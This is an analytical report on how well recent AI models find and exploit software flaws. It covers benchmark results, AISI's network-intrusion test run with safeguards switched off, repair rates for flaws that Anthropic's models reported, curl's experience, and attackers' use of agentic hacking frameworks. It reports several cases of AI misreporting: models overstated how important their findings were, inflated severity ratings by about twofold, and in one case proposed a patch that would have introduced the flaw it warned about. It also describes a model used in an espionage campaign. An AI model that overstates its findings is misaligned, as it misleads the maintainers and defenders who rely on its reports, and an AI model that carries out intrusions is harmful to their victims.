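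ExploitBench soon became too easy as well. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it. But MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* describes that test as containing 20 serious V8 flaws, not 41, so the score is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 18 of 41. On a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. The newer flaws may have been harder, or the model may have seen discussions of the older ones in training. Either way, 39.0% is a better guide to how it would handle a newly disclosed flaw.

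### XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview

XBOW, whose automated tester had led HackerOne's ranking, also evaluated Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the model missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6 did, and 55% fewer when it could read the source code. These figures are relative, so the share of flaws Mythos Preview missed depends on how many Opus 4.6 missed. With a 42% reduction, Mythos Preview would have missed 29% of the flaws if Opus 4.6 had missed half, and about 6% if Opus 4.6 had missed 10%.

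Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* quotes XBOW's view that Mythos Preview was "good, but less powerful, at validating exploits" and sometimes overstated the practical importance of its findings. Confirming a flaw in a website takes different skills from taking control of a browser's memory, which may explain the apparent conflict with ExploitBench.

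Like AISLE and Semgrep, XBOW profits if customers think that a model needs extra software, and its head of AI described a model as "a brain without a body". The test is private, and Epoch AI could not confirm further details of it. XBOW published odds (successes divided by failures) instead of success rates, which makes gaps near the top look larger. For instance, a rise from 90% to 95% takes the odds from 9 to 19. The result supports the view that Mythos Preview was better at reading source code, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

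### Zero Energy, December 2026

By then AISI had built a much harder network, Zero Energy, over five months. It imitates the network of a company that does sensitive research and follows many standard defensive practices. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a route for attackers in The Last Ones but did not plant one in Zero Energy.

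AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both models had succeeded in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 of 12 runs, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6 Astra completed 11 of 11, and an unrelated fault cut its twelfth run short. Twelve successes in a row are consistent with a true success rate as low as 74%, but even that rate would be high enough for most attackers.

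GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Headlines tended to cite the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some coverage compared that time with the five months AISI had spent building the network, which is a different task from breaking into it.

Whether a test condition matters depends on the conclusion a reader wants to draw. Suppose the conclusion is that these models can take over a well-secured but unwatched network by themselves once they are inside it. Three of the conditions then make little difference:

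- AISI switched off the safeguards that make the public versions refuse to help with hacking. Refusals would have hidden what the models can do.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold.
- GPT-6 Astra's unfinished run would lower its success rate only to 92%, even if it counted as a failure.

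The evidence is weaker for the conclusion that an ordinary customer could use the public model to break into a real company. The setup error may have let the models skip the work of getting in, and a customer would also have to get round the safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of attempts to evade those safeguards, but a determined attacker can try more than once.

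The absence of defenders matters even more. Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders and responding to them, so the test can't show whether the models would have gone unnoticed for 15 hours. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, another outside tester, gives a reason to doubt that they would have. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on individual network attack tasks but only 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

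Irregular also saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets", although both Astra models broke into AISI's hardened network. The testers must have set different standards for "hardened", so a reader should look for the list of defences instead of relying on that word.

The models were hampered by having no internet access and by the small network, which had no cloud systems or real users and so offered fewer ways in, though it also took less time to explore. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair for the models' technical abilities, but a live defence team could still lower their success rate.

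The lack of defenders cannot explain the change from no successes by GPT-5.6 Sol, released only in July, to success in every completed run, since no model faced defenders. AISI notes that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The result is still strong evidence of rapid progress, and AISI said it supported OpenAI's own "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

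### Adjusting a score

A reader can correct for most of these problems in five steps, shown here using Mythos Preview's main result on ExploitGym, 157 of 898 flaws (17%).

1. Check the version. Epoch AI uses this result for the April release, so it needs no correction for the early checkpoint. It is out of date as a measure of the best models, however, since noze gives GPT-6 Astra's score as 42.4%.
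2. Remove impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a takeover at all. At 65%, that leaves about 584, and Mythos Preview's score rises to 27%.
3. Consider the budget. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview kept finding more exploits, while Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing after the first 30 minutes. The two-hour score is therefore too low for a patient attacker using Mythos Preview.
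4. Consider the number of attempts. If every feasible flaw had the same 27% chance on each try, three tries would succeed on 61% of them. If the model always solves the same 157 and never the others, three tries would still give 27%. The truth lies somewhere between.
5. Put the defences back. Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences on, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 of the 157.

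Those 45 are 5% of all the flaws, or about 8% of the 584. For a company whose systems have standard defences, this is a better starting point than 17%. It is probably a little low, because the model had to exploit a flaw twice for it to count among the 45, and nobody retried the flaws it had missed the first time. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview typically succeeded in two of three attempts on a flaw it could exploit. At that rate, repeating the test without any defences would have produced only about 105 successes, so the defences would account for the drop from 105 to 45, not the whole drop from 157.

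The adjustments also change the comparison with GPT-5.5, which exploited 120 flaws without defences and 21 with them. Mythos Preview exploited 1.3 times as many as GPT-5.5 without defences and 2.1 times as many with them. On the Linux kernel, though, GPT-5.5 led by 22 to 12 without defences and 8 to 3 with them.

Both models also broke into many of the test systems through a different flaw from the one they had received. Wang and colleagues excluded these break-ins from the main score, which makes sense for judging how dangerous a particular flaw is. But an attacker doesn't care which flaw works. If every break-in without defences counts, Mythos Preview has 226 and GPT-5.5 has 210, which suggests the models are nearly equal. The same experiment also produced a score of 45 against 21, which could be used to argue that Mythos Preview is twice as good.

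## Following reported flaws to confirmation and repair

Benchmarks measure what a model can do in a test, but software becomes safer only when somebody confirms a flaw, repairs it and gets the repair onto people's machines. Anthropic's dashboard has unusually detailed counts of these steps for flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models have found in open-source software. The largest count on 2 November 2026 was 37,966.

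### From 37,966 findings to 629 repairs

Those 37,966 are candidate findings. A candidate can reach the maintainers either after an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges it real and writes a report, or when Anthropic sends the model's own report directly, often because the maintainers asked for everything the model produced.

| Stage | Number | Share of all findings | Share of an earlier stage |
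|---|---|---|---|
| Findings | 37,966 | 100% | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% | |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 15.8% | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 4.9% | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported without review | 3,225 | 8.5% | |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 9.6% | 71.5% of those reported |
| Repaired upstream | 629 | 1.7% | 12.4% of those reported |
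| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 217 | 0.6% | 34.5% of those repaired |

"Upstream" means that the project has released a repair, whether or not anyone has installed it.

Of the findings in this table that outside firms reviewed, 94.2% were real. The firms mostly get the findings that look most serious, so that rate can't be applied to all 37,966 findings to estimate that 35,800 are real flaws. The 0.6% repair rate is the smallest count of repairs divided by all findings, most of which no maintainer has seen. The relevant figure for judging how maintainers respond to reports is 12.4%.

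Journalists mix up these denominators too. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, wrote that maintainers had received 4,866 of 5,276 unique flaws, "almost 13%". The correct share is 92%, and 13% is what 4,866 makes up of all 37,966.

By subtraction, about 28,400 of the findings (75%) had neither received an outside review nor been counted as reported. The firms had rejected another 367 and confirmed 4,147 that Anthropic had not reported, in some cases because the flaw was already known and in many because Anthropic and the firms lacked the staff. Together, these groups make up 87% of the findings, and they are missing from the repair count for reasons that have little to do with maintainers.

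### VulnCheck's criticism and the reply

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the same record as close to a failure. Its author, Patrick Garrity, pointed out that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. The ledger also held 419 withdrawn entries and 1,654 duplicates, nearly eight times the total number of fixes. Garrity doubted that a true positive rate of 94.2% could be right given so many duplicates and withdrawals.

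*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), on the German site KIberblick, is the most careful reply. It accepts Garrity's individual numbers but notes that he used the 217 entries marked "fixed" instead of the 629 repairs upstream. The choice affects the trend even more. The dashboard showed 421 upstream repairs in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so the increase by November was 208, not 15. The ledger probably lags because Anthropic reveals an entry's details only after the disclosure window closes. VulnCheck's own tally of 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic also suggests that 217 is too low, since developers usually publish a CVE along with a repair.

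Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding of the same bug as another of its own findings. Garrity instead took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first. The true positive rate counts duplicates as valid, so it can be high even when there are many of them.

Still, most of the duplicates probably reached maintainers, who had to spend time on two reports of one bug. In October, Poireault reports, Anthropic said that it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports. By November the dashboard showed only 3,225, and Anthropic explained that it had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. The drop of about 1,700 is close to the number of duplicates. Duplicates may also inflate the headline total. They make up 23% of the ledger, and if the same were true of all the findings, 37,966 would shrink to about 29,400.

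Cornelißen also objects that the public record leaves out what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, credits about 50 partners with finding more than ten thousand serious flaws in the first month. That work could easily outweigh everything on the dashboard, but few outsiders can check it. The figure of 629 may therefore not capture the programme's whole effect, but the partners' total is a poor reason to assume a much larger one.

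VulnCheck has a commercial interest here because it sells data that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to repair first, and that data is worth more to customers who believe they face a large number of unimportant ones. Cornelißen's site also has a stake, though a smaller one, because it runs its own AI search for flaws. According to the site, careful checking has got 80% of its 120 findings repaired. Anthropic had not answered Poireault's request for comment when his article appeared.

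### How severe the flaws were

In its May update, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found 6,202 high or critical flaws in open-source projects. Reviewers, nearly all from outside firms, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 1,587 valid and confirmed 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) as high or critical. Anthropic therefore expected nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 to be confirmed as high or critical.

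In the November dashboard, the firms agreed that 96% of the findings Claude rated high or critical belonged in one of those two categories, compared with 69% of the valid findings in May. Some of the difference may be real improvement. But the November figure covers only findings in the ledger, which Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic prioritizes the most serious ones. A flaw that Claude rated high and a firm rated low is therefore less likely to be included. May's figure is the better guide to the model's unfiltered ratings, though it doesn't come from a random sample either.

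Maintainers were stricter than the firms. In September, Garrity compared the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated. Claude had put 91.5% of them in the top two severity categories, while maintainers had put 51.3% there. Maintainers know how people use their program and which attacks it is meant to resist. Anthropic says that Claude does not have each project's severity rules when it assigns a rating. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree. Garrity complains that the ledger omits the answers behind each severity score, so outsiders cannot tell which judgement caused the gap.

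If maintainers' ratings of those flaws were typical, May's count of 6,202 serious flaws would fall to about 3,150. Claude's ratings were inflated by a factor of about two, which is a serious fault in a tool used to decide what to repair first. The lower count still supports April's claim to have found thousands of serious flaws.

### curl's year of reports

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program and library that phones, cars and televisions use to transfer data. He writes publicly about nearly every batch of security reports the project receives, so curl is the best-documented case of what maintainers are sent.

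*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes how curl's security team of seven received three or four reports a week in 2025 and quickly dismissed most of them as rubbish. Many came from people who had pasted in whatever a chatbot told them. curl's bounty for confirmed vulnerabilities encouraged such reports, and the project closed it. Its current policy rules out rewards and asks people not to "lazily paste massive, AI-generated explanations".

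The reports later improved. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) objected to the word "slop" because, by October 2026, AI-assisted reports were typically correct, though far too long. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL said in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) that AI reports had been "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's were now as good as those written by people and sometimes better.

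Anthropic's announcement had led Stenberg to expect a long list of vulnerabilities from Mythos. Somebody with access to the model ran it on 178,000 lines of curl's code, and the report he received on 6 May listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours' work, curl's security team decided that three were documented behaviour, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a low-severity vulnerability. The scan also found about twenty ordinary bugs, with hardly any false alarms. Stenberg concluded on daniel.haxx.se that the excitement about the model had been "primarily marketing".

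Stenberg's code was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 repairs in curl over the previous eight to ten months, and he warned that projects that had not run such scans would probably find a huge number of flaws if they did. The Mythos scan also left flaws in curl for others to find. AISLE (2026) announced on 24 June that its system had found six new curl vulnerabilities, including the oldest ever reported in curl. The accompanying curl release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, a record. The comparison is unequal, though, because it sets one scan with Mythos Preview against weeks of searching by many people, whom Stenberg's post had drawn to the code.

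Anthropic's models did better in the autumn. *OSS Scanner* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes Stenberg crediting Anthropic's new scanning service with finding one of the worst curl vulnerabilities in years. This was probably the memory flaw that Stenberg rated high severity in *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) and that curl 8.23.0 fixed in October.

From 26 October, curl's maintainers required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that anyone could help assess them. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, described the key maintainers as overloaded and the change as a way to survive, and reported that more than 90% of submissions in recent years had been below high severity.

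curl nevertheless joined the scanning service, OSS Scanner, and on 5 November received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Anthropic's scanner had rated one medium and the rest low. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the final verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- 3 were not bugs.
- 1 had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

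The scanner therefore found a real problem in 41 of 45 cases (91%) and a vulnerability in 5 (11%). Reports to wolfSSL, an encryption library, had a similar pattern. One of its developers, quoted by Cornelißen, said that 72 of 74 reports were valid (97%) and that five became CVEs (7%). A lab can accurately advertise "over 90% valid" for the same set of reports that a maintainer accurately describes as nine out of ten not being vulnerabilities.

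Stenberg notes in the scanner's favour that curl had recently raised its bar for calling something a vulnerability. VulnCheck used an interim count from curl, with 19 of 34 reports rejected, to question the 94.2% rate. That argument is weak because no outside firm had reviewed those reports and nearly all were about minor flaws, while the 94.2% comes from reviewed findings that Anthropic thought more serious. Pogorelec reports a small test of the scanner itself, in which testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version and judged 85 fit to report, 11 real but duplicates, and one invalid. Anthropic published that result, and it already employed the testers to check its reports.

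Stenberg reports in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November. In May, its total over nearly three decades was 188. Many people and tools contributed to the 81, so a single low-severity flaw from the May scan is a poor measure of AI's effect on curl's workload.

### Why Firefox looked so different

Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 that it found while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had fixed with Opus 4.6's help two versions earlier. They made up 64% of Mozilla's 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026. The model found little in curl, so a reader who knew only one project's results would misjudge how the model did on the other.

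Size explains much of the difference between Firefox and curl. Firefox has on the order of 20 million lines of code, so curl's rate of one flaw in 178,000 lines would give about 110 flaws. A browser is also more exposed to attack, because it runs programs written by strangers every time somebody opens a web page. Many of its worst flaws are in the code that runs those programs, and curl has no equivalent.

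The searches differed as well. Mozilla's own engineers had the model and could keep running it, while the curl project received one report from one scan. Other AI tools had already checked curl repeatedly. Mozilla also pays people to repair Firefox, which affects how quickly it fixes a flaw once it is found.

Most open-source projects have had much less scrutiny than curl and have far fewer staff than Firefox, so a forecaster might expect a model to find many flaws in them and maintainers to repair those flaws slowly.

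### Why repair lags behind discovery

Some of the gap between reported and repaired flaws is due to delay. Suppose a lab reports 100 flaws in its first month, 200 in the second, 400 in the third and 800 in the fourth, and that maintainers repair every flaw exactly three months after hearing of it. By the end of the fourth month, they have repaired 100 of the 1,500 flaws, or 7%, although they will eventually repair them all.

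Delay can't fully explain why so many of Anthropic's reports had no repair, although the number of reports did increase quickly. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and made 97 repairs, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Even if all of November's 629 repairs were for those reports, 61% of the reports would still have had no repair more than five months later. Some of them were duplicates or false alarms. Still, software makers repaired about 97% of the flaws in Project Zero's 2019 figures within roughly 90 days.

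Maintainers made about 100 repairs a month both from May to September and from September to November. Over the whole period, Anthropic's count of reports grew by about 650 a month. At 100 repairs a month, fixing the 4,458 reported flaws without a repair would take nearly four years, though some will never need one.

People's time is the scarcest resource at every step. Anthropic says in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it cannot validate findings as fast as its models produce them. The number of findings without outside review rose from 21,119 in May to 31,590 in November. Maintainers are short of time too. According to Anthropic's May update, they took two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw, and some had asked the company to slow down.

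Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* reduces the work of the company's reviewers by having maintainers who volunteer check the reports themselves. It is meant for projects that already keep up with verified serious reports. Cornelißen objects that it therefore helps the projects that need it least, while a library maintained by two people in their evenings has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. Unreviewed reports also carry no deadline, so a real flaw can go unfixed indefinitely without users hearing of it. That seems a reasonable tradeoff to avoid imposing deadlines on false alarms, but it removes the pressure that got flaws fixed when Project Zero reported them.

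Waiting to report flaws creates extra work, because other people find the same ones. In the ledger, Garrity found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Models can write repairs, but people have to check those too, because many of the AI-written patches that Zhang and colleagues studied passed the automatic tests and were still wrong. The password-manager company 1Password also found faulty patches in its 2026 study of AI-written repairs, but the study covered only six flaws, too few to show how common faulty patches are. Anthropic warns in its terms for OSS Scanner that suggested patches may be incomplete or break something. At curl, a few suggested patches were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to read the long report and write the repair.

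Organisations then take weeks to install even a good repair. By Stenberg's count, curl runs in over twenty billion places. The owner of a car or television can't update the copy inside it and has to wait for the manufacturer.

### What a low repair count can mean

A low count reflects badly on the model if maintainers have examined the reports and rejected them. curl's maintainers examined and rejected 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities the scanner claimed to have found. The scanner was clearly poor at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs in curl, perhaps because it didn't know the project's rules.

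When maintainers agree that a flaw is real but haven't repaired it, the usual reason is that they lack the time or staff. The best evidence comes from companies working on their own code. In its May update, Anthropic reported that customers had used the weaker Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, while open-source projects had made 97 repairs from all its reports. The companies needed no disclosure process and had staff to do the work. No independent party checked how serious the 2,100 vulnerabilities were, but if the model's ability limited repairs, a weaker model could hardly have produced more than twenty times as many.

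By November, maintainers had not acknowledged 1,452 of the 5,087 reports. Those reports are not evidence for or against the model, because maintainers may not have read them.

High repair counts can also mislead. Thirteen days after the scanner's email, curl's maintainers had dealt with all but 11 of the 41 real problems, a far better rate than the dashboard's 12.4%. But most of those problems were ordinary bugs that no user had run into, and Stenberg was wondering whether to leave the programme. It would help if Anthropic published, for each month's reports, the numbers that maintainers had accepted as vulnerabilities, rejected and repaired 90 days later, along with the maintainers' own severity ratings.

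## Checking whether attackers have gained the capability

While maintainers worked through these reports, criminals and spies had the same months to put AI to use. A model that can exploit flaws does not cause harm by itself. Somebody must have access to it or to a similar one, enough skill to direct it, and a reason to attack. The target must have a weakness that the model can use, and its defenders must fail to stop the attack in time. Any one of these can hold back harm for a while, and each calls for different evidence:

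| What limits the harm | Evidence that the limit is weakening | Why the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Attack tools and models found in use | Researchers and hired testers use the same ones |
| Skill | Tests with beginners | People rarely publish their failures |
| Motive | Who attacks, and what they take | Many attackers are never identified |
| Targets | Flaws that attackers exploit, and how soon after disclosure | Counts cover only attacks that somebody noticed |
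| Defenders' response | Incident reports and losses | Victims report late or not at all |

Motive is probably changing least. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects hostile groups to keep roughly the goals they have now, but to pursue them faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. Scale matters because

break-ins = attackers × attempts per attacker × share of attempts that succeed

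If AI lets the same attackers try ten times as many targets and their success rate halves, they will still break into five times as many.

Better flaw-finding directly affects only some attacks. Exploited flaws were the most common way into victims' systems in Verizon's 2026 data, but they accounted for only 31% of breaches, according to Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026). The rest began in other ways, such as with a stolen password.

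### What 1.4% of 100,000 means

VulnCheck's count of new CVEs in 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares this with another tracker's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that VulnCheck believes researchers found most of the new flaws with AI's help. VulnCheck also said that the share of flaws attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%.

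That sounds reassuring, but a steady share of a doubled total means about twice as many exploited flaws:

0.014 × 48,150 ≈ 674

0.014 × 100,222 ≈ 1,403

The share was higher in 2025. In *State of Exploitation 2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 884 flaws with the first evidence of exploitation in 2025, or 1.8% of that year's CVEs. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) also shows that the share fell, from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. A rise from 884 to 1,403 would be 59%, not 100%.

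Even 59% depends on whether the 1.4% was up to date in November. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 495 newly exploited flaws between January and June. To reach 1,403 by mid-November, the total would need to have grown by about 200 a month, up from 83 a month in the first half of the year. Either exploitation jumped in the second half or VulnCheck was repeating its first-half ratio. The percentage alone doesn't show which happened, so a forecaster should look for the number of exploited flaws.

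There are two other reasons to distrust the ratio. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which by itself raises the total, so Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of exploitation, never divides one count by the other. The two counts also cover different sets of flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows that 148 of the 495 exploited flaws had been public for more than a year, so the ratio's CVE count did not include them.

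Direct counts of exploited flaws have risen, but by very different amounts. VulnCheck's monthly average was 12% higher in the first half of 2026 than in 2025. According to Cisco's researchers, additions to CISA's list of exploited flaws rose 37% in a year, while published CVEs rose 105% (quoted in Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Google, which counted only flaws that were both disclosed and exploited within the same period, found 127 in all of 2025 and 141 from January to August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), a 67% increase in the monthly rate.

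None of these increases should be credited entirely to AI, because exploitation was already growing. The security company Rapid7 (2026) found that the number of newly disclosed serious flaws that attackers used rose from 71 to 146 during 2025, before Mythos Preview existed. If Google's count measures roughly the same thing, growth in 2026 was no faster than in 2025.

The counts also depend heavily on who collects them. VulnCheck runs real, vulnerable machines as decoys and saw attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws on them. CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

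### Two exploited flaws out of 442

Critics of Anthropic's warnings often point out that, by November, VulnCheck knew of attacks on only two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. At the general rate of 1.4%, it would have known of attacks on about six.

But the general rate is too high to compare with Anthropic's flaws. Many exploited flaws enter the catalogue because an attack revealed them, which will rarely happen with a flaw that a lab finds first and reports privately. For 116 of the 495, evidence of exploitation appeared before the CVE was a day old. Another 148 had been public for over a year, generally longer than Anthropic's flaws have been. Removing both groups leaves 231 exploited flaws out of roughly 35,000 CVEs published in that half-year, or 0.65%. Applied to 442 flaws, that rate gives 2.9, so two is about what one would expect from ordinary flaws of the same age.

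Early repair should also keep the number of exploited flaws low. Suppose attackers would eventually have found 20 of the 1,000 flaws that a lab reports. If users install repairs for all 1,000 first, attackers exploit none of them, and a catalogue of exploited flaws lists none. The count would also be zero if all 1,000 flaws were harmless. The figure of two in 442 therefore fits both a programme that prevented many attacks and one that found little that attackers wanted.

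Microsoft's October update contained 1,415 advisories, and Hinton reports that attackers had already exploited one of the flaws. This is good news because it suggests attackers had found few of the flaws before the update, but it cannot show how many they later used against people who had not installed it.

The result is less reassuring for a wider collection of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws. Garrity found attacks on 14 of them (1.3%) and concluded that such flaws are no more dangerous than others, but the expected number after the same adjustment is only about seven. The excess may mean that AI tools find flaws that are unusually useful to attackers, or that people take more care to record how a flaw was found once attacks have made it well known.

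One of the 14 was in BeyondTrust, a product that companies use to control remote access. An AI research agent from Hacktron AI found it. After its disclosure in February, attackers exploited it before many users had patched it. Google saw one group exploit it within four days, and five more within a week.

### Attackers are getting faster after disclosure

The median time between a CVE's publication and the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's breakdown by age shows what changed:

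| Age of the flaw when evidence of exploitation appeared | Per month, 2025 | Per month, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet public, or public for less than a day | 21.3 | 19.3 |
| 1 to 31 days | 6.7 | 12.5 |
| 32 to 365 days | 19.0 | 26.0 |
| Over a year | 26.7 | 24.7 |
| All | 73.7 | 82.5 |

Exploitation in the first month after disclosure nearly doubled, while the number of flaws exploited before or at disclosure fell slightly. Chance would very rarely produce so large a change in the second row. That change fits what Google's researchers think, which is that attackers may find it easier to have models study patches and announcements than to search for zero-days. Brumley's group showed in 2008 that a machine could do part of this work.

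Companies that monitor software for attacks may also have noticed them sooner, which would produce a similar table. A third of the 495 flaws were in software for managing websites, and Patchstack, a company that monitors WordPress plugins, was the first to report attacks on 70 of them. VulnCheck's own comparison, which groups flaws by when they were published, shows about 200 exploited within 31 days, against 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024. On that measure, exploited flaws mostly moved from the first row of the table to the second, and the total barely changed.

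Counts of published exploits are a poor substitute for either measure. VulnCheck's researchers had reviewed more than 17,800 public exploits and write-ups by mid-August, nearly as many as in all of 2025. Peterson (2026) explains in *Death By 20,000 PoCs* that fake AI-written exploits have become common for well-known flaws, and that the team usually rejects entries because they contain no exploit code.

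### The autumn of 2026

Officials had seen a surge in patches by September, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months, but *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still had not seen exploitation increase.

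Three weeks later the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This seems to conflict with the statement of 3 November, but the NCSC may have written its annual report some time before releasing it. Both statements could also be true, because AI-assisted attacks can rise while the total stays flat if existing attackers switch to AI tools. The coverage gives no count of incidents, so readers cannot tell how much of the rise comes from switching.

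The NCSC says attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that take a goal from the operator, divide it into steps, run hacking tools and choose the next step based on the results. Security testers built such software for authorised break-ins. Attackers combine it with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The agency found that these attacks exploited no new types of weakness and said ordinary good practice would prevent nearly all of them. The frameworks are also easy to detect for now because they generate a lot of conspicuous activity.

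ARTEX, the framework that officials mention most, shows how quickly access can spread. It was released as open-source software in July 2026, and attackers adopted it within weeks, according to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026). GitHub removed it on 8 October after reports of abuse. A search of internet records up to 24 November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some of these belong to researchers and hired testers, so the figure is not a count of attackers, but the removal clearly did not stop people from getting copies.

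The Hacker News also describes two campaigns that outside companies traced to Chinese groups using ARTEX:

- Microsoft said that a group it calls Storm-0940 tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud accounts. In several attacks it went from first targeting an organisation to privileged access in under three hours.
- The security company CrowdStrike said that Vapor Panda targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, and got far enough to plant malicious software at nine.

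A success rate of nine in 200, or about 4.5%, is low for each target but still means nine serious intrusions from one campaign. The number of attempts therefore matters as much as the skill behind each one.

On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns against government, police and other critical organisations worldwide since at least October. It named no victims and gave no count. It also announced no arrests, according to Skinner (2026), *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. Earlier that week, CISA had said it had responded to "numerous" incidents involving these frameworks, but it did not separate attempts from successful break-ins. In the campaigns documented so far, people still chose the targets and supervised the work.

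One of the few figures comes from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring (Nippon.com, *Double Trouble*, 2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate, too large an increase to dismiss as ordinary variation. However, one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports, and the article reports only that people think many of the cases involved AI.

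Together, these reports are good evidence that attackers widely adopted AI tools between August and November, but weaker evidence of how many additional victims there were. Japan's figures suggest there were many, though nobody has published a similar count for Britain or the United States.

Losses are even less helpful. The FBI attributed $632 million of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams in 2025 to AI-assisted fraud, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. The bureau thinks the AI share may be understated because victims often cannot tell that a voice or message is synthetic. But victims handed over this money after being deceived, so the losses don't show whether attackers can exploit software.

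### Four cases of disputed attribution

Evidence that AI took part in an attack is usually divided among several parties. The company that runs a model can read the attacker's instructions but may not see what happened on the victim's network, while the victim sees only the network. If attackers run an open model on their own machines, only they have the instructions.

**Claude and the espionage campaign.** In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to spy on companies and governments. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, Anthropic claimed that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently and that the group tried to infiltrate about 30 targets, succeeding in some cases.

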